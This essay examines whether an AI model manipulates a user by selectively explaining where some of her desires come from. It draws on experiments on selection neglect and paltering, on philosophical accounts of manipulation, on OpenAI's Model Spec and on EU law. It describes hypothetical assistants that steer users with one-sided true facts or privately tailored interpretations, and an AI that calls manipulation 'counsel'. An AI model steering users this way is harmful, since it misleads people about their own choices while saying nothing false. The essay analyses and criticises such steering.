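A listener who understands the selection is also hard to push in any one direction over many conversations. If the assistant can't find four unflattering facts among the ten, it says nothing. If Maya knows this rule, she should then become about 94% confident. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the 60% and the 94% average out to the 70% she started with. If she doesn't account for the selection, her confidence falls to 32% in the 72% of cases where the assistant finds its four facts and stays at 70% in the rest, for an average of about 42%. An assistant talking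 to many people like her could lower their average confidence in a disfavored desire without telling any of them anything false.

She can resist this without being sure of the assistant's rule, provided she considers that it may be choosing facts selectively. Suppose she knows there were ten facts and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant picks unflattering ones whenever it can, and otherwise picks four at random. Four unflattering facts would be unusual in a random selection, so hearing them should raise her suspicion from 10% to about 58%. Her confidence in the wish should then fall to about 48%, well above 32%.

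The effect would be less tidy in real life than in this example. Maya's guilt about leaving, her Sunday phone calls and her unease when her father mentions his back may all describe the same fact, and one unflattering fact should lower her confidence in the desire only from 70% to about 61%. If desires she would endorse have unflattering origins as often as other desires do, none of these facts should change her confidence. The example also concerns her confidence in the desire, and only experiments can show whether the desire itself weakens when she learns where it came from.

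If she also began 70% sure of the promotion, she is still 70% sure of it, because nobody has said anything about where that wish came from. Her confidence in the two wishes was equal and now differs by 38 points.

### Do people correct for what they aren't shown?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unraveling directly in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In their simple game, one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so the unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the receiver to react, and on average they predicted this accurately. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

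Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied why people make this kind of mistake. In his experiment at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers, each from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added others only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants' pay depended on how accurate their final estimate was.

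Participants knew the rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. A control group saw the same numbers, plus a stand-in for each number hidden from the main group. The stand-in was 70 if the hidden number was below 100 and 130 if it was above. The main group could have worked out the stand-ins themselves, so both groups had the same information.

In one round, someone who followed the first number, 150, would then see 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. Two more numbers were hidden but had to be below 100, and counting each as 70 brings the estimate down to 110, the right answer. The control group's average answer was 109.8. The main group's was 119.4, about halfway between 110 and the 130 that comes from ignoring the hidden numbers.

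Enke scored each answer from 0 for full correction to 1 for complete neglect. The main group averaged 0.49, about halfway, but participants were split. Across the main group and two variants of it, 60% of participants typically answered at one extreme or the other, as did 87% of those who answered consistently. An assistant's selective facts might similarly leave some users unmoved and move others a long way.

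Enke ran several further versions to find out whether people neglected the hidden numbers because they didn't think of them or because they found the correction too hard. In one, the computer chose at random which numbers to hide, so there was no bias to correct for, yet many people still just averaged the numbers they could see. In another, he made the visible numbers harder to add up for one group (for example, 150, 104, 148 and 114 instead of 130 four times). The hidden numbers were all 70s in both groups and equally easy to infer, but people with the harder sums neglected them more. In a third, a short on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers reduced neglect by about half. These results suggest that many people never thought of the hidden numbers.

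If so, an absorbing answer from an assistant may make Maya's neglect of the missing fact worse, since she will be busy thinking about her guilt. Unlike the participants in Enke's experiment, she can supply that fact herself if something reminds her of it, because the classmate is in her own memory. But the participants had other advantages over her, since they knew how many numbers there were and how the computer chose which to show, and they earned more by getting the answer right.

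Practice may not help much. Enke gave one group six practice rounds with feedback before the main task and found no sign that they neglected missing information less. Jin and colleagues' results leave more room for learning from repeated feedback. But both experiments could give feedback because their questions had correct answers. Maya can't get that kind of feedback, since nobody can show her the life she didn't choose or tell her how she would have felt about the orchard if she had heard the rest.

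Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from the results of others' investments. The neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. No player was trying to mislead the others, and an assistant's selection could also be unintended.

### Misleading people with the truth

Sometimes the selection is deliberate. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, studied paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying by omission, which is passively leaving a mistaken belief uncorrected. For example, when a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems, the owner replies that it started without trouble last week at five below zero. The reply is relevant enough to sound like an answer, but it leaves out that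 the car twice failed to start in the past year and needed a mechanic.

They put 550 online participants in the position of this car owner. Participants could earn a dollar if the car sold, and had a 30% chance of selling it if they told the truth. One group could instead lie outright, with an 80% chance of a sale, and the other could palter, with a 60% chance. Although paltering was less likely to sell the car, 71% of those offered the palter chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie. On a seven-point scale of how ethical each option was, participants gave the palter 4.05 and the lie 2.12.

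A second experiment measured how well paltering works on its targets. Eighty students each played the seller of a piece of land, face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth at most $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When sellers asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered, saying for example, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

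| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter misled sellers nearly as well as the lie did, and the difference in price between the two wasn't statistically significant. Sellers trusted all three types of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyer's real plan. Sellers then rated the palterers' honesty at about 3 out of 7, not significantly better than the liars', and the truthful buyers' at about 6.

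*Artful Paltering* also has a survey in which 52% of 184 executives said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. That figure needs more caution than the results of the two experiments above. Francesca Gino, a co-author, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In *Living #49*, Many Co-Authors' record of who handled the data, three of her four co-authors say she was involved in collecting the survey data, but not the data for the experiments. The fourth doesn't know.

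The palter in the land sale clearly distorted a belief about means. It changed what the sellers thought their land would fetch, but they wanted money throughout. Maya's false impression, that one of her wishes has a suspicious past and the other doesn't, is less definite. She forms it in much the same way, though, by taking a true statement as a fair answer to her question.

Paltering feels more honest to the person doing it, so a developer might also be slow to object to a system that palters. A team that checks the accuracy of its assistant's statements one at a time would find nothing wrong with the reply about guilt. Rogers and colleagues studied only people, and language models may palter more or less readily than people do.

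### A different reading of the same facts

Suppose the assistant leaves nothing out. It lists the guilt, the grafting, the rivalry and the year as a manager, and Maya remembers them all. It can still influence her by telling her what they mean.

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) present a theory of persuasion in which both sides already know the facts. The persuader offers an interpretation, or "model", that specifies how likely those facts would be under each possible conclusion. The listener accepts it if, given her prior beliefs, it explains the facts better than the interpretation she already has. She then updates her beliefs in the way that would be correct if the new interpretation were right.

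Suppose that since moving to the city, Maya has gone home for every harvest but never in winter. Here are three ways to read this pattern, with invented figures. As before, she starts out 70% sure that she would endorse her wish to go back. The fit is how likely the pattern would be overall, given that starting point.

| Interpretation | Chance of this pattern if she would endorse the wish | Chance if she wouldn't | Fit | Her confidence after accepting it |
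|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who want the life also come for the winter pruning, and nostalgic people come only for the harvest | 10% | 80% | 31% | 23% |
| She comes when the family needs help and she can get leave | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| People who want the life give up their holidays to pick fruit, and others mostly don't | 80% | 20% | 62% | 90% |

Her confidence ends up anywhere from 23% to 90%, though she knows the same facts in each case. The assistant can suggest the first interpretation without asserting it, for example by saying, "I notice you've never gone back in winter. What do you make of that?"

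An interpretation can change someone's beliefs only so much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that interpretations that fit better change beliefs less. At the extreme, if an interpretation makes the facts certain whatever the truth is, it fits perfectly, but she learns nothing from the facts. More generally, by Bayes' rule, her confidence in a conclusion after accepting an interpretation can't exceed her earlier confidence divided by the fit. Maya starts 30% sure that she *wouldn't* endorse the wish. To make her 90% sure, the assistant would need an interpretation with a fit of one-third or less, and she would accept it only if she had no interpretation that fit better.

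Maya often might not have a better explanation, because most people have never worked out why they visit their parents when they do. But if her brother is in the room, he can say that she comes at harvest because that is when their parents need her. His explanation fits better, so she accepts it and returns to 70%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition between persuaders tends to have this effect, because it favors interpretations that make the facts unsurprising. This protects Maya from being steered. But if nostalgic people really do come only for the harvest, her visits were evidence about what she wants, and her brother has persuaded her to ignore it.

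Even if Maya hears the truth, she may not believe it. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, a wrong interpretation often persuades people because it fits the facts better than the right one. The right account of her visits might be mostly accident, with a cheap fare one year, a cousin's wedding the next and flu every other Christmas. That account makes her pattern of visiting at harvest and never in winter look like a coincidence, so a story about nostalgia will seem to explain more.

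Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that someone trying to persuade several people does better with private messages tailored to each. A newspaper columnist has to give all readers the same interpretation, and some will have a better one of their own. An assistant talks to its users one at a time, and they don't hear what it tells the others. It could suggest to Maya that going home only for the harvest is a sign of nostalgia. If it favored another user's wish to go home, it could suggest that giving up every holiday to pick fruit is a sign of devotion.

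## Is it manipulation if every statement is true?

If an assistant attributes one user's trips home to nostalgia and another's to devotion, depending on which wish it favors, it hasn't lied to either of them, but many people would still call it manipulative. Philosophers who study manipulation mostly agree that it doesn't require lies, but they disagree about what it does require.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes ordinary manipulation, which people meet in daily life, from "global" manipulation, which reprograms all or most of a person's mind and features in debates about free will. Maya's case is ordinary, because she keeps her memories and most of her other wants and could still decide to go back to the orchard.

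Whether the assistant manipulated her may depend on why it mentioned her guilt but not her rivalry. Four versions of the story are worth comparing:

- The developer thinks people should put careers before ties to home, and trains the model to question the latter.
- The model picked up the same bias from its training text, and nobody intended it.
- The AI sincerely thinks that Maya would be unhappy on the orchard, and tries to talk her out of it.
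- Maya asked for the critique. She said, "Give me the best case against trusting my wish to go home."

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses in making decisions. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. Lying is one way to manipulate someone. Others include playing on their emotions and framing information to invite a certain interpretation.

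The developer who intends the bias fits this definition. Maya can see the remark about guilt and may notice that it bothers her, but she doesn't know that the assistant withheld an equally awkward remark about the promotion. This exploits selection neglect, the weakness that Enke measured.

Susser and colleagues don't count purely informational nudges as manipulative. Their example is nutrition labels, which encourage people to slow down and reflect. The remark about guilt does that too, so a defender of the developer might argue that it isn't manipulative either. But nutrition labels help shoppers because every box has one. If a government required sugar labels only on the brands it disliked, each label would be accurate and shoppers would still get the wrong idea about which cereal was sweetest.

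In the version where nobody intended the bias, there is no manipulation on this view, although Maya hears the same words. The sincere AI manipulates her unless it tells her what it is trying to do. Susser and colleagues allow that this manipulation could be justified, since a greater benefit can outweigh the harm of manipulation. When Maya asks for a one-sided critique, she knows that it is one-sided, so nothing important is hidden from her.

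The philosopher Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation needn't be hidden. In one of his examples, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how advertisers target people. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She hasn't planned to have children and does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the advertisers manipulated her, even though she understood both their method and their motive. The example isn't decisive, because a reminder that she is turning thirty could also prompt honest thought about children.

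His other objection is stronger. Whether a car salesman is manipulating a buyer should depend on what the salesman does, not on how alert the buyer is. But if manipulation has to be hidden, the salesman stops manipulating as soon as the buyer sees through him. Klenk also worries that defining manipulation as hidden would lead governments to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. Susser and colleagues can partly answer him, since they say that a manipulator whose target catches on has still attempted manipulation.

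The dispute matters for the recruitment service described earlier, which could print a notice about its fee on every page. The notice would make the service's motive less hidden, but users still wouldn't know which facts about their lives the assistant had left out.

### Faulty attitudes

The philosopher Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator intentionally influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the standards for such attitudes. Beliefs should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should fit the danger. Iago makes Othello jealous of a faithful wife, knowing that the jealousy is unwarranted. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant of the recent attempts to clarify the concept. Noggle's account is "influencer-centered" because the standards that matter are the influencer's own.

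The developer manipulates Maya even if it sincerely believes that a career would be better for her and so, by its own standards, is improving her desires. It changes those desires by leaving her with the impression that only one of her wishes has a doubtful history. The developer knows this is false, and the belief is faulty by anyone's standards.

An AI that sincerely considers guilt an important fact about a wish, and rivalry a trivial one, may not be manipulating Maya. It is mistaken, but it isn't trying to give her any attitude that it regards as faulty. This result is uncomfortable because a developer could train a model to share the developer's opinions about which facts are relevant, as well as about how to live. The more thorough the training, the less the model would count as a manipulator, though the developer might still count as one if it knew better.

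*The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, which defends Noggle's theory against a challenge from the philosopher Moti Gorin, adds that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions and is therefore wrong unless something outweighs the deception. This is a natural way to describe Maya's case. She asked for help understanding what she wants, and she assumes the assistant is trying to give it. If it is trying to get her to stay in the city, she is mistaken about its purpose, even though everything it says about her is true.

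### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. The definition requires neither secrecy nor faulty attitudes. Klenk originally called this lack of concern carelessness. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made people picture someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care, so he now calls it indifference.

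The definition correctly allows that a remark can be true, relevant and still manipulative. Maya's guilt may be a good reason to think twice about the orchard, and the assistant's remark reveals it. But a developer that wants her in the city chose the remark because it works, and would have chosen flattery about her management skills if that had worked better.

The sincere AI resembles two of Klenk's examples, parents and the paternalistic designers of people's choices. They may care a great deal whether someone has good reasons to go along with them, but they still manipulate that person if they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals those reasons. Klenk doesn't treat "manipulation" as a term of blame, and suspects that it is often permissible with young children. Maya is an adult who asked a serious question, so the assistant doesn't have that excuse. If it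 told her everything it knew that bore on her happiness, including the facts that favored the orchard, it would no longer be manipulating her.

When nobody intends the bias, it is hard to find anyone with an aim. Klenk leaves open whether software can be a manipulator, and mentions recommender systems designed to keep users engaged. A model trained to earn high ratings from users might have something like an aim that includes no concern for users' reasons, but a habit picked up from the training text may not be aimed at anything.

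By Klenk's definition, a critique that someone requests is usually not manipulation, because a good critique consists of reasons. But suppose a smoker asks the assistant to say whatever will put him off cigarettes. The assistant might then choose its words purely for their effect. That would be manipulation by the same definition, even though the smoker asked for it and few people would object.

| Version of the case | Hidden influence | Faulty attitudes | Indifference to reasons |
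|---|---|---|---|
| The developer intends the bias | Manipulation | Manipulation, if the developer knows that Maya will get a false picture | Manipulation |
| Nobody intends the bias | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless the model has an aim of its own |
| The AI sincerely thinks the wish is bad for her | Manipulation, unless the AI is open about its purpose | Manipulation only if the AI knows that it is giving a false picture | Manipulation, if the AI picks whatever works |
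| Maya asked for the critique | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, if the critique gives real reasons |

Under all three accounts, the unintended bias barely counts as manipulation, if at all, yet it could lead as many people to the city as the intended one. Asking whether a bias is manipulation is therefore a poor way to decide whether it needs fixing, though it is a better way to decide whom to blame. A developer that measures the bias and leaves it in place can no longer call it an accident, but even then the developer may not be trying to steer people toward a particular choice.

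Manipulation and loss of autonomy can also occur separately. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so only experiments can show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. It also seems possible to lose autonomy without being manipulated, since a bias that nobody designed could take away some of a person's control over the direction of her life.

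### In the assistant's defense

There is a good case that the assistant did nothing wrong. Maya wanted to understand herself, and the assistant told her something true, relevant and hard to see for herself. Knowing about the guilt leaves her better equipped to decide. People value friends who do this. A friend who asks, "Are you sure this isn't about your father?" doesn't first work through every other motive you might have, and nobody accuses her of bias. Every answer leaves out almost everything that could be said, so no answer could satisfy a general rule against selecting facts.

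By the time Maya opens the app, her parents, her employer and many advertisers have had a chance to shape what she wants, and none of them gave her a balanced account. If the assistant says nothing about where her desires came from, those earlier influences keep their advantage. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, make a similar argument about the design of choices. As Susser and colleagues summarize it, designers can't help influencing people, so they might as well do it in ways that benefit those people.

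Much of this is right, and it shows that an assistant shouldn't simply avoid the subject of origins. But it doesn't justify telling Maya about only one of two equally doubtful histories. True information reliably improves choices only when people allow for how somebody selected it, and many people don't.

The comparison with friends also counts against the assistant. Imagine a friend who points out vanity in every plan that would take you to another city, but never in one that would keep you nearby. Each remark might be fair, but after a few years you would notice the pattern and start to discount her remarks, and you might well call her manipulative. You could do this because you had known her for years, knew she would miss you, and had other friends to ask. Maya has less to go on, since she doesn't know the assistant's goals or what it tells other users.

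The fact that influence is unavoidable doesn't make all of it equally good. A cafeteria has to put some dish at eye level, but it doesn't have to choose the one with the highest profit margin.

### Is there a line between counsel and manipulation?

Steven Byrnes doubts that any of these definitions could mark a firm boundary. He argues that people's long-term goals are partly unsettled and that other people's words help to settle them. He has found no principled way to tell the welcome kind of influence ("providing counsel") from the unwelcome kind ("brainwashing").

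Byrnes traces the everyday distinction to the picture of free will described earlier, in which a want starts with the person who has it. If Bob deceives a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people follow the causes back through her to Bob and stop there, although Bob's will has causes too. They see the press as an expression of his will and her as his instrument. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to see people as systems that respond predictably to their circumstances, and thinks a rule against manipulating them would then no longer constrain it.

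He also thinks that people choose the word partly by whether they approve of the influence. They say "counsel" or "inspiration" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't, which is why a famous self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that wanted a certain outcome, and also wanted not to manipulate anyone, could pursue the outcome and call what it was doing helpful counsel.

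Asking people afterward whether they minded wouldn't settle whether they were manipulated. Byrnes points out that a brainwashed person would be happy to have been brainwashed, so the judgment should come beforehand. If Maya takes the promotion and says a year later that she is grateful for the advice, her gratitude may be one of the advice's effects. Another possible standard is what she would conclude if she had unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Advice would then be counsel if it pushed her toward that conclusion and manipulation if it pushed her away from it. Byrnes thinks this standard is worth considering, but he isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

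Byrnes's argument concerns future AI with motives loosely modeled on human ones, and he declines to comment on language models. A blurred boundary is less of a problem for today's assistants, because some cases are still clear. An assistant that hides half the evidence because its operator earns a commission is manipulating, and one that answers a request for criticism is giving counsel. Some readers replied to Byrnes that human judgment can settle the cases in between well enough. That is plausible as long as those judgments stay stable, but Byrnes worries that a persistent system could gradually shift the norms behind them.

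Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, couldn't define the difference between counsel and manipulation, so in 2024 he proposed penalizing an AI for both as a stopgap. The penalty would depend on how far a person's values had moved from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage harmless activities, such as talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse than that, because plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms agreed and said he worried about an AI warping his values with a series of facts. But he meant the penalty to cover only changes to a person's values, so the AI could still tell him that the store was closed, which would change only his plans. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection.

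For Maya, the stopgap would rule out both one-sided replies. It would probably also rule out the balanced one, which could weaken either wish, so she would get no answer. And it would treat her life without the AI's advice as the neutral standard, although her recruiter and parents would still be trying to influence her.

### Informing without steering

A more promising proposal is that an AI should give people relevant information without optimizing for what they end up wanting. Maya's wishes might change because of what she learned, but nobody would have chosen the information to change them in a particular direction. Byrnes says this proposal matches people's intuitions fairly well and has many advantages.

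He rejects it for the advanced AI he wants, which would work out difficult truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He thinks a system that didn't care what its listeners believed afterward would explain things badly. He wants something more like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices that you are confused and keeps looking for a better way to put the point. That is a form of optimization directed at someone's beliefs, and beliefs are closely connected to desires.

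Caring whether Maya understands seems different from caring where she lives, so the two kinds of indifference in this debate are compatible. Klenk objects to an influencer who doesn't care about revealing reasons, while this proposal calls for an AI that doesn't care which wish wins. An assistant could work hard to give Maya a clear view of the guilt, the grafting, the rivalry and the year as a manager, and have no stake in her decision. It might predict that a clear view would lead her to choose the city. But if her history had been different, the same effort would have led her to choose home, whereas an assistant that wanted her in the city would still have tried to steer her there.

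The distinction is harder to maintain when the assistant has a theory about Maya. Another reader of Byrnes's argument observed that the disagreeable nerd looks much like a sincere conspiracy theorist, who also notices your confusion and patiently tries to clear it up. Even an assistant with no preference about where Maya lives could be convinced that nostalgia explains her wish, and keep "helping her understand" until she agreed.

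The proposal also does little about accidental bias. An assistant that isn't optimizing for anything about Maya's wishes can still bring up guilt more readily than rivalry.

### What OpenAI tells its models

At least one developer, OpenAI, has a rule that applies to selective truths in its Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). The section "Don't have an agenda" forbids the assistant to steer users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Steering could include concealing relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". The Spec also counts it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user understands to be true.

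This wording comes from the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. The August 18, 2026 update dealt with relationships between assistants and teenagers, false premises, and candor about the assistant's own limits, along with "a few other small changes". Neither summary mentions a change to the rule on agendas.

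In one of the Spec's examples about objectivity, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. The approved answer gives advantages and drawbacks of each. The rejected answer lists only reasons for adopting, such as the number of animals in shelters. That answer can fail even if every reason it lists is true. OpenAI, however, objects to its moralistic tone, which it says might alienate people with valid reasons for choosing a breeder.

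In the other example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved answer begins "Absolutely!" and talks about history, family and freedom. The rejected one adds a lot about the country's failings and the need for critical reflection. Here the approved answer is more one-sided. OpenAI objects to the rejected answer because it implies there is a correct way to celebrate.

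The examples are consistent if the aim is to answer the question the person asked. Someone choosing between two options needs to hear about both, while someone who wants reassurance about a harmless wish doesn't need it examined. On that reading, Maya should have heard about both of her wishes, but if she had only asked whether it was all right to want to go home, a warm yes would have been enough. An assistant could still show bias by reassuring people about some wishes and questioning others, even if each reply looked acceptable by itself.

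In the Spec's closest example to Maya's case, a user's feelings about a relationship have changed. In the approved reply, the assistant suggests thinking back to when the change began and what was happening at the time. In the rejected reply, it announces that the relationship is over. OpenAI therefore accepts questions about where a feeling came from as a way to support someone's autonomy, at least when the assistant leaves the answer to the user.

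The Spec also permits most persuasion on request. When a user writes that taxes are bad and adds "Change my mind", the assistant should argue for taxes. By the same logic, it could give Maya the critique she asked for. The Spec applies less clearly to accidental bias. Its rule on agendas forbids attempts to steer, and a habit left over from training isn't an attempt. The default rule of objectivity, which calls for fair treatment of significant views, comes closer to covering it.

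The Spec gives operators, which it calls developers, considerable freedom. In one example, an operator tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer is a flat no, followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It says it generally allows operators such broad latitude, although some intentional deception breaks its usage policies. Explicit instructions can also override the rule against lying by omission, which is only a default.

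The recruitment service could probably tell its assistant to "explore any hesitation about accepting an offer" without breaking any rule the model would recognize. OpenAI's general commitment in the Spec not to let people use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation might still apply, but the instruction sounds like ordinary customer care. The Spec is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where the assistant mustn't let outside customization cause omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

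OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they follow it.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

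These conditions don't require a false statement. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibited practices, published the same month, describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, and a selection of true facts can mislead. Such a selection can also impair an informed decision, since Maya decides without a fact she would have wanted to consider. Selective debunking could therefore meet the conditions about technique and effect, especially if a developer or operator designed it to change people's decisions.

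The guidelines recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, even though the word "purposefully" seems to exclude accidents. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people relevant and accurate information. An assistant that answered Maya's request for a critique would count as engaging in lawful persuasion.

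The requirement of significant harm is the hardest to meet. A woman with a well-paid job she quite enjoys hasn't obviously suffered any, even if she would have been happier in an orchard. A court would have to compare her life with one she never lived. The ban would be easier to apply if an assistant undermined someone's wish to stay in treatment, or to keep savings that the operator hoped to get.

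European consumer law is more explicit about true statements. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business can mislead consumers through its overall presentation "even if the information is factually correct", or by leaving out important information. A practice can break the rules without causing the consumer significant harm. But the directive concerns decisions about buying, paying for or keeping a product, so while it could cover a shopping assistant that debunked a customer's wish to save money and spared her wish for a new car, it would be much less relevant to an assistant that talked Maya out of the orchard.

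## Do people change what they want when told where the wanting came from?

Maya's leaning toward the city is an assumption of the example. A real person might dismiss the remark about guilt, or want the orchard more after hearing it. The closest experiments studied teenagers' liking for junk food. One of them found changes that lasted for months, though it is less clear that being told where the liking came from caused them.

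### Exposing the makers of a craving

In an experiment published in 2016, Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and colleagues gave more than 450 eighth graders sealed packets of reading and writing exercises that took about half an hour. *Why interventions to influence adolescent behavior often fail but could succeed* (Yeager, Dahl and Dweck, 2018) describes the packets. One group read an exposé, written like a news article, about how food companies pay scientists to make junk food addictive and hired former tobacco executives to market it to children. According to the article, the executives won't let their own children eat it. The students then read quotations from angry older students, such as football players, who had sworn off junk food, and wrote to a future student about how they would defy the companies by eating well. A second group got standard material about the long-term benefits of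 a good diet, and a third got no healthy-eating message.

The next day the principal offered the whole grade a snack pack as a reward for good behavior during state testing. Students who had read the exposé picked items with 3.6 grams (9%) less sugar than the other two groups, which didn't differ from each other. The difference was a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small. According to Chicago Booth's *Broccoli v. French fries* (2016), the exposé raised the share of students who chose water over sugary drinks by 7 percentage points, and the share who swapped an unhealthy snack for a healthy one by 11.

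Bryan, Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa tried a longer version in 2019, with 362 students. After reading the exposé, students drew and wrote on pictures of food advertisements to make them truthful. Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing* reports that, over the remaining three months of the school year, boys in this group bought 31% less unhealthy food and drink in the cafeteria than boys given ordinary health lessons.

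Girls bought about the same whichever lesson they had. Science News Explores' *Youthful rebellion leads some teens to eat better* reports that girls in both groups bought slightly fewer unhealthy foods. The researchers couldn't tell whether both lessons had worked on the girls or neither had. They suspected that ordinary health lessons might influence girls by mentioning calories, which could add to the pressure to be thin. Yet the exposé made girls' immediate reactions to junk-food marketing more negative, just as it did boys'. So a story about where a craving came from may change how a person feels about something without changing her behavior more than a health lesson would.

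A later trial in Spain was less encouraging. *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025) tested an adapted version on 592 adolescents at three schools and found no reduction in how much unhealthy food they reported eating. They reported eating more fruit and vegetables a week later, but the gain had faded by three months. When the researchers asked students at the end why they ate unhealthy food, the most common answer was that it tasted good. The researchers had cut the lessons from 100 minutes to 50 and relied on students' own reports, whereas Bryan's team had cafeteria records. Still, the trial was larger than the 2019 experiment, and it found no effect on the outcome closest to debunking, which is whether people turn away from the thing they crave.

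*Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (Galla et al., 2021) took the same approach to social media in two experiments with 2,733 American high school students. The text students read explained how companies keep people engaged, for instance with endless scrolling and feeds that refresh like slot machines. Pittwire (2021) reports that it also invited readers to "fight back". Students who read it were more motivated to control their use than those who got a traditional message or none. In the second experiment, they were also more aware of addictive designs three months later. But awareness and motivation are easier to change than habits, and the evidence that anyone spent less time online comes from girls' own reports.

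### Was it the origin story?

Besides an origin story, these lessons gave teenagers an enemy, admired older students to copy and a way to feel independent. Yeager and colleagues think the exposé worked partly by making healthy eating look like something independent-minded people do. In the 2016 experiment, students who read the exposé respected healthy eaters more than students given the traditional lesson did, and this difference statistically accounted for roughly 30% of the exposé's effect on their choice of snacks. The figure is only suggestive, because the experiment did not randomly vary how much students respected healthy eaters. It also leaves most of the effect unexplained, and knowledge of the marketing could account for some of that.

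van de Wetering, Grapsas and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting adolescents' pro‐environmental behavior*, came closer to separating the facts from the call to rebel, though on a different subject. All of their 319 Dutch participants, aged 12 to 17, watched a video explaining that palm oil production destroys rainforest. For one group the video went on to accuse the companies of putting profit before the earth, and asked, "Will you rise up?" These teenagers had stronger intentions to protect forests, and more of them signed a petition, than those who saw only the explanation. The video wasn't about the origins of anyone's desires, so it can't show that origin stories have no effect. It does show that a call to rebel can add something to the facts.

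The exposé also didn't tell any student about his own past. It gave everyone the same explanation, which included someone to blame. Maya has no one to blame for her guilt unless she decides that her parents put it there, and she wouldn't be joining a movement by staying in the city. Her story is more personal than the exposé, which might make it more persuasive, but we can't tell from these experiments.

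The exposé was one-sided, but for a cause most people would support. It was about junk food, though companies also advertise nuts and bottled water. This was selective debunking if the researchers chose junk food only because they wanted teenagers to eat less of it, but not if they chose it because its marketing is more manipulative than other food and drink marketing.

### Explanations without an enemy

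Preston and Epley (2005), in *Explanations versus applications*, studied the effect of explanation without urging people to rebel. In three experiments, people valued a scientific or religious belief more after using it to explain other observations, and less after thinking of explanations for the belief itself. Value here meant how meaningful, relevant and important a belief is to the person who holds it, not how true it seems.

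That makes the result more relevant to desires than most research on beliefs, but applying it to Maya takes a further step. If wishes work the same way, an assistant could lower her regard for the orchard by explaining her wish for it as a product of guilt. It could raise her regard for the promotion by using her wish for it to explain other things about her, such as why she stays late at work and reads about management on vacation. Both explanations could be true, and the assistant would not have to criticize either wish.

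Research on nudges suggests that learning what caused a choice doesn't generally undermine it. A nudge is a way of setting up a choice that influences people without forbidding anything or changing prices. For example, a charity might tick the box for a donation in advance. Researchers can then add a note saying that the charity ticked it to encourage giving. If knowing this undermined the choice, more people would untick the box when they saw the note.

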